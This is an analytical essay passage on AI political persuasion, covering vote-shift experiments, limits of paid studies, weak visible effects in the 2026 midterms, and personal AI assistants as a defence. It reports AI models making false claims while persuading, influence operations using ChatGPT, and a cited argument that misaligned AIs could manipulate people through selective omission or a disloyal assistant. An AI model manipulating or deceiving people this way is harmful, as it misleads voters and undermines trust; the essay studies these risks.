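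In the United States, the AI shifted Donald Trump's supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, it moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points. According to Vanguard, David Rand, one of the senior researchers, said that about one in 25 American respondents and one in ten in Canada and Poland changed how they would vote if the election were held that day. He added that people may not vote the way they intend, and about two thirds of the American effect had disappeared a month later.

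Simon reports that these conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video ads do, and Tadepalli puts the effects at several times those of typical political ads. Data from the campaign archive analysed by Hewitt and colleagues roughly support this. Its ads from the 2020 presidential race moved vote choice by 0.85 points on average right after viewing, less than a quarter of the American figure for AI. The comparison is only rough because the two sets of experiments used different people, years and questions. An ad also takes much less time than a conversation, which may explain part of the difference.

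Competition and familiarity may limit persuasion, which would explain the smaller effect in the United States. Americans had been hearing arguments for and against Trump for nearly a decade, so an AI could tell them little that was new. But the countries differ in many other ways, and three elections are too few to tell which differences mattered.

The experiments also suggest that the same AI tools may work differently for opposing sides. Most of the claims the researchers checked were accurate, but AIs supporting right-leaning candidates made more false ones. Rand attributes this to the models' training data. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Vargiu and Nai warn that AI persuasion can exploit "imbalances in what the models 'know'", even when the models are told to be truthful. The inaccuracy does not necessarily put the right at a disadvantage, since Science News reports that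 the AIs were equally persuasive when they made false claims.

### What paid participation leaves out

Lin and colleagues recruited their participants through online platforms for short paid jobs. Someone paid to talk to a chatbot will read its second message even if the first one bored her, whereas a resident at home can close the window. The payment therefore ensures that participants receive the messages, and the experiment measures only how much people change their views once they are listening.

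Tadepalli calls this "easy-mode persuasion" and gives two further reasons for it. People who agree to take part probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly, and they trust the AI by default. The first reason seems weak, because people mostly sign up for such studies to earn money, and someone who needs money can still have firm views on abortion. The second is doubtful for these experiments, because participants knew in advance that they would be talking to an AI that would try to persuade them. A campaign that hid its purpose would face less suspicion.

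Paid experiments also leave out much of what happens between a conversation and a decision. After an ordinary chat about the high street, the resident might mention it to her husband, see a poster against the closure and hear a shop owner complain before she votes. An experiment that asks for her opinion straight away measures the message's effect before any of this happens.

### Little visible influence in 2026

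Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in 2023 that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it had superhuman general intelligence. By late 2026, AI had beaten expert humans at persuasion in experiments, and several writers were asking why so little seemed to have changed outside those experiments.

Tadepalli looked first at the November 2026 US midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads and acknowledged that the ads weren't very effective. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending and lost badly. If AI messages had won over voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

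This is good evidence that AI ads didn't produce an enormous swing, but it can't exclude a modest one. Polls can be wrong by several points for many reasons, and they already include anyone the ads persuaded before the poll was taken. A party that expects to lose may also spend more on new methods. Most importantly, the experiments in which AI beat human experts tested conversations, not ads.

A few campaigns used chatbots to hold text conversations with voters. One reported that 1.7% of the people it targeted replied, and that between 10% and 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, a campaign that targeted 20,000 voters would get 340 replies, and roughly 30 to 70 of those people would keep going for an hour. The low reply rate shows how hard it is to start a conversation, but these figures don't measure how much the people who replied changed their minds.

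Tadepalli's other main example is covert propaganda. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models covered five operations, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The report is from 2024, when models were weaker, and OpenAI can describe only the operations it has caught. Still, the operators had strong motives and few scruples, and a very persuasive AI should have won them at least some real readers.

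Linch had reached a similar view a month before the midterms. Simon also expects practical obstacles to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whether the user is a swindler or a health service trying to get people to stop smoking. He cites attention as one obstacle and the difficulty of changing existing views as another.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as persuasion. Linch's broad definition includes capturing attention and building relationships, so an AI that nobody listens to is a poor persuader. Simon and Tadepalli treat attention as a separate obstacle, so the same AI may be an excellent persuader that lacks an audience. On either definition, the lack of visible influence is evidence that no AI in use today can win over an unwilling public, but it is much weaker evidence about what such an AI could do with people who listen.

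One reply to the sceptics is that hardly anyone has used conversational AI on voters yet. If 1% of American voters had talked to a persuasive chatbot, and one in 25 of those had changed their vote, only one vote in 2,500 would have changed. An observer would not have noticed a swing that small, even if the effect had been as large as in the experiments. Tadepalli could answer that if chatbots worked, campaigns would use them more. But campaigns adopt new methods slowly, as the gradual spread of Swayable's ad tests shows.

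Another reply concerns elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Linch notes that practical and ethical constraints make elicitation difficult in experiments, and that nearly all studies published before June 2026 used models from 2024 or 2025. Campaigns may do worse than researchers, for instance by using a cheap model with a single page of instructions. Given the gap between typical and optimised conversations in the levers study, careless use could easily reduce the persuasive effect by a third.

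Real effects may be hard to detect. If 1.7% of the voters a chatbot contacts reply, and it moves them by 4 points, the average effect across everyone contacted is 0.07 points. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a trial would need about 4 million people to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. Private conversations also leave little evidence for journalists to find.

These replies could be used to explain away almost any absence of influence, so they need to be tested. At the same response rate, a campaign that contacted about 72,000 voters would hear back from about 1,200. Software would assign half of them to a persuasive conversation and half to a neutral one. Participants would be unpaid and free to leave. If few of them skipped the final survey, the trial could detect an effect of 4 points. If a leading model with careful instructions had almost no effect on such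 people, poor elicitation and the difficulty of detecting effects would no longer convincingly explain the result.

### An assistant on the listener's side

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests that listeners could have AI of their own. He objects that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. If AI transforms medicine and industry within a few years, he argues, people should also get much better tools for protecting themselves. Against superpersuasion, he proposes a less centralised internet and a personal AI that runs on the user's own device and acts in their interest. The persuader would then face both the listener and "a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer" working for her.

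Simple versions exist, such as Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. Buterin cites it and expects a natural market for protection from scams. A more capable assistant could correct some of the errors that let persuaders exceed the limits in the economic models. In the earlier example, where a campaign publishes one survey on ten websites, the assistant could tell the resident that all ten describe the same survey. This would bring her belief down from 91% to the 2% that the evidence justifies.

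Omissions are harder to correct than repetition. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* tentatively suggests that an AI often won't need to lie, because it can highlight many pieces of evidence for one side and ignore the rest. An assistant that checked only whether each statement was true would approve a letter written this way. It would also have to look for the missing evidence, and it could not find nine unfavourable surveys that the campaign had never published. It could at least warn her that campaigns seldom publish unfavourable surveys.

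Buterin admits that getting everyone to use such tools would be very difficult in the time the scenario allows. If a conversation moved unprotected listeners by 14 points and an assistant removed 70% of that effect, the average listener would still move by about 12 points if a fifth of residents had an assistant, and by about 5 if nine in ten did. He therefore suggests starting with politicians, civil servants and key people in companies, many of whom already consult several AIs. A town could equip its councillors within a week, but a persuader who won over the unprotected voters could have those councillors replaced.

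The attacker may also have the better model. An assistant that runs on a phone will usually be smaller than a model in a data centre, and its owner may not be able to tell when it has missed something. This matters less if checking an argument is easier than building one. Leaders have long managed advisers they couldn't fully trust by listening to several with conflicting interests, which works reasonably well as long as the leader understands enough to judge between them. Using several AI assistants this way would fail if the issues became too complicated for the user, or if the assistants were all copies of the model trying to persuade her. Buterin accepts that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else, so he wants AI capabilities to spread widely.

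The assistant could also persuade its owner, who trusts it and pays attention to it. Running it on her own device makes it harder for a company to change its behaviour secretly, but doesn't prove that it was loyal to her when she installed it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* says there is no clear reason why further training would make a model seek the truth if it is already trying to convince people of something false.

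Even a good defence against persuasion can come too late to undo the effects. Later conversations can reverse many false beliefs, as the conspiracy experiments showed, and residents who have fallen for one misleading campaign will probably read the next one more carefully. But if an AI persuades the council to sell the car park behind the high street, and a developer builds flats on it, councillors who change their minds the following year won't get the car park back.
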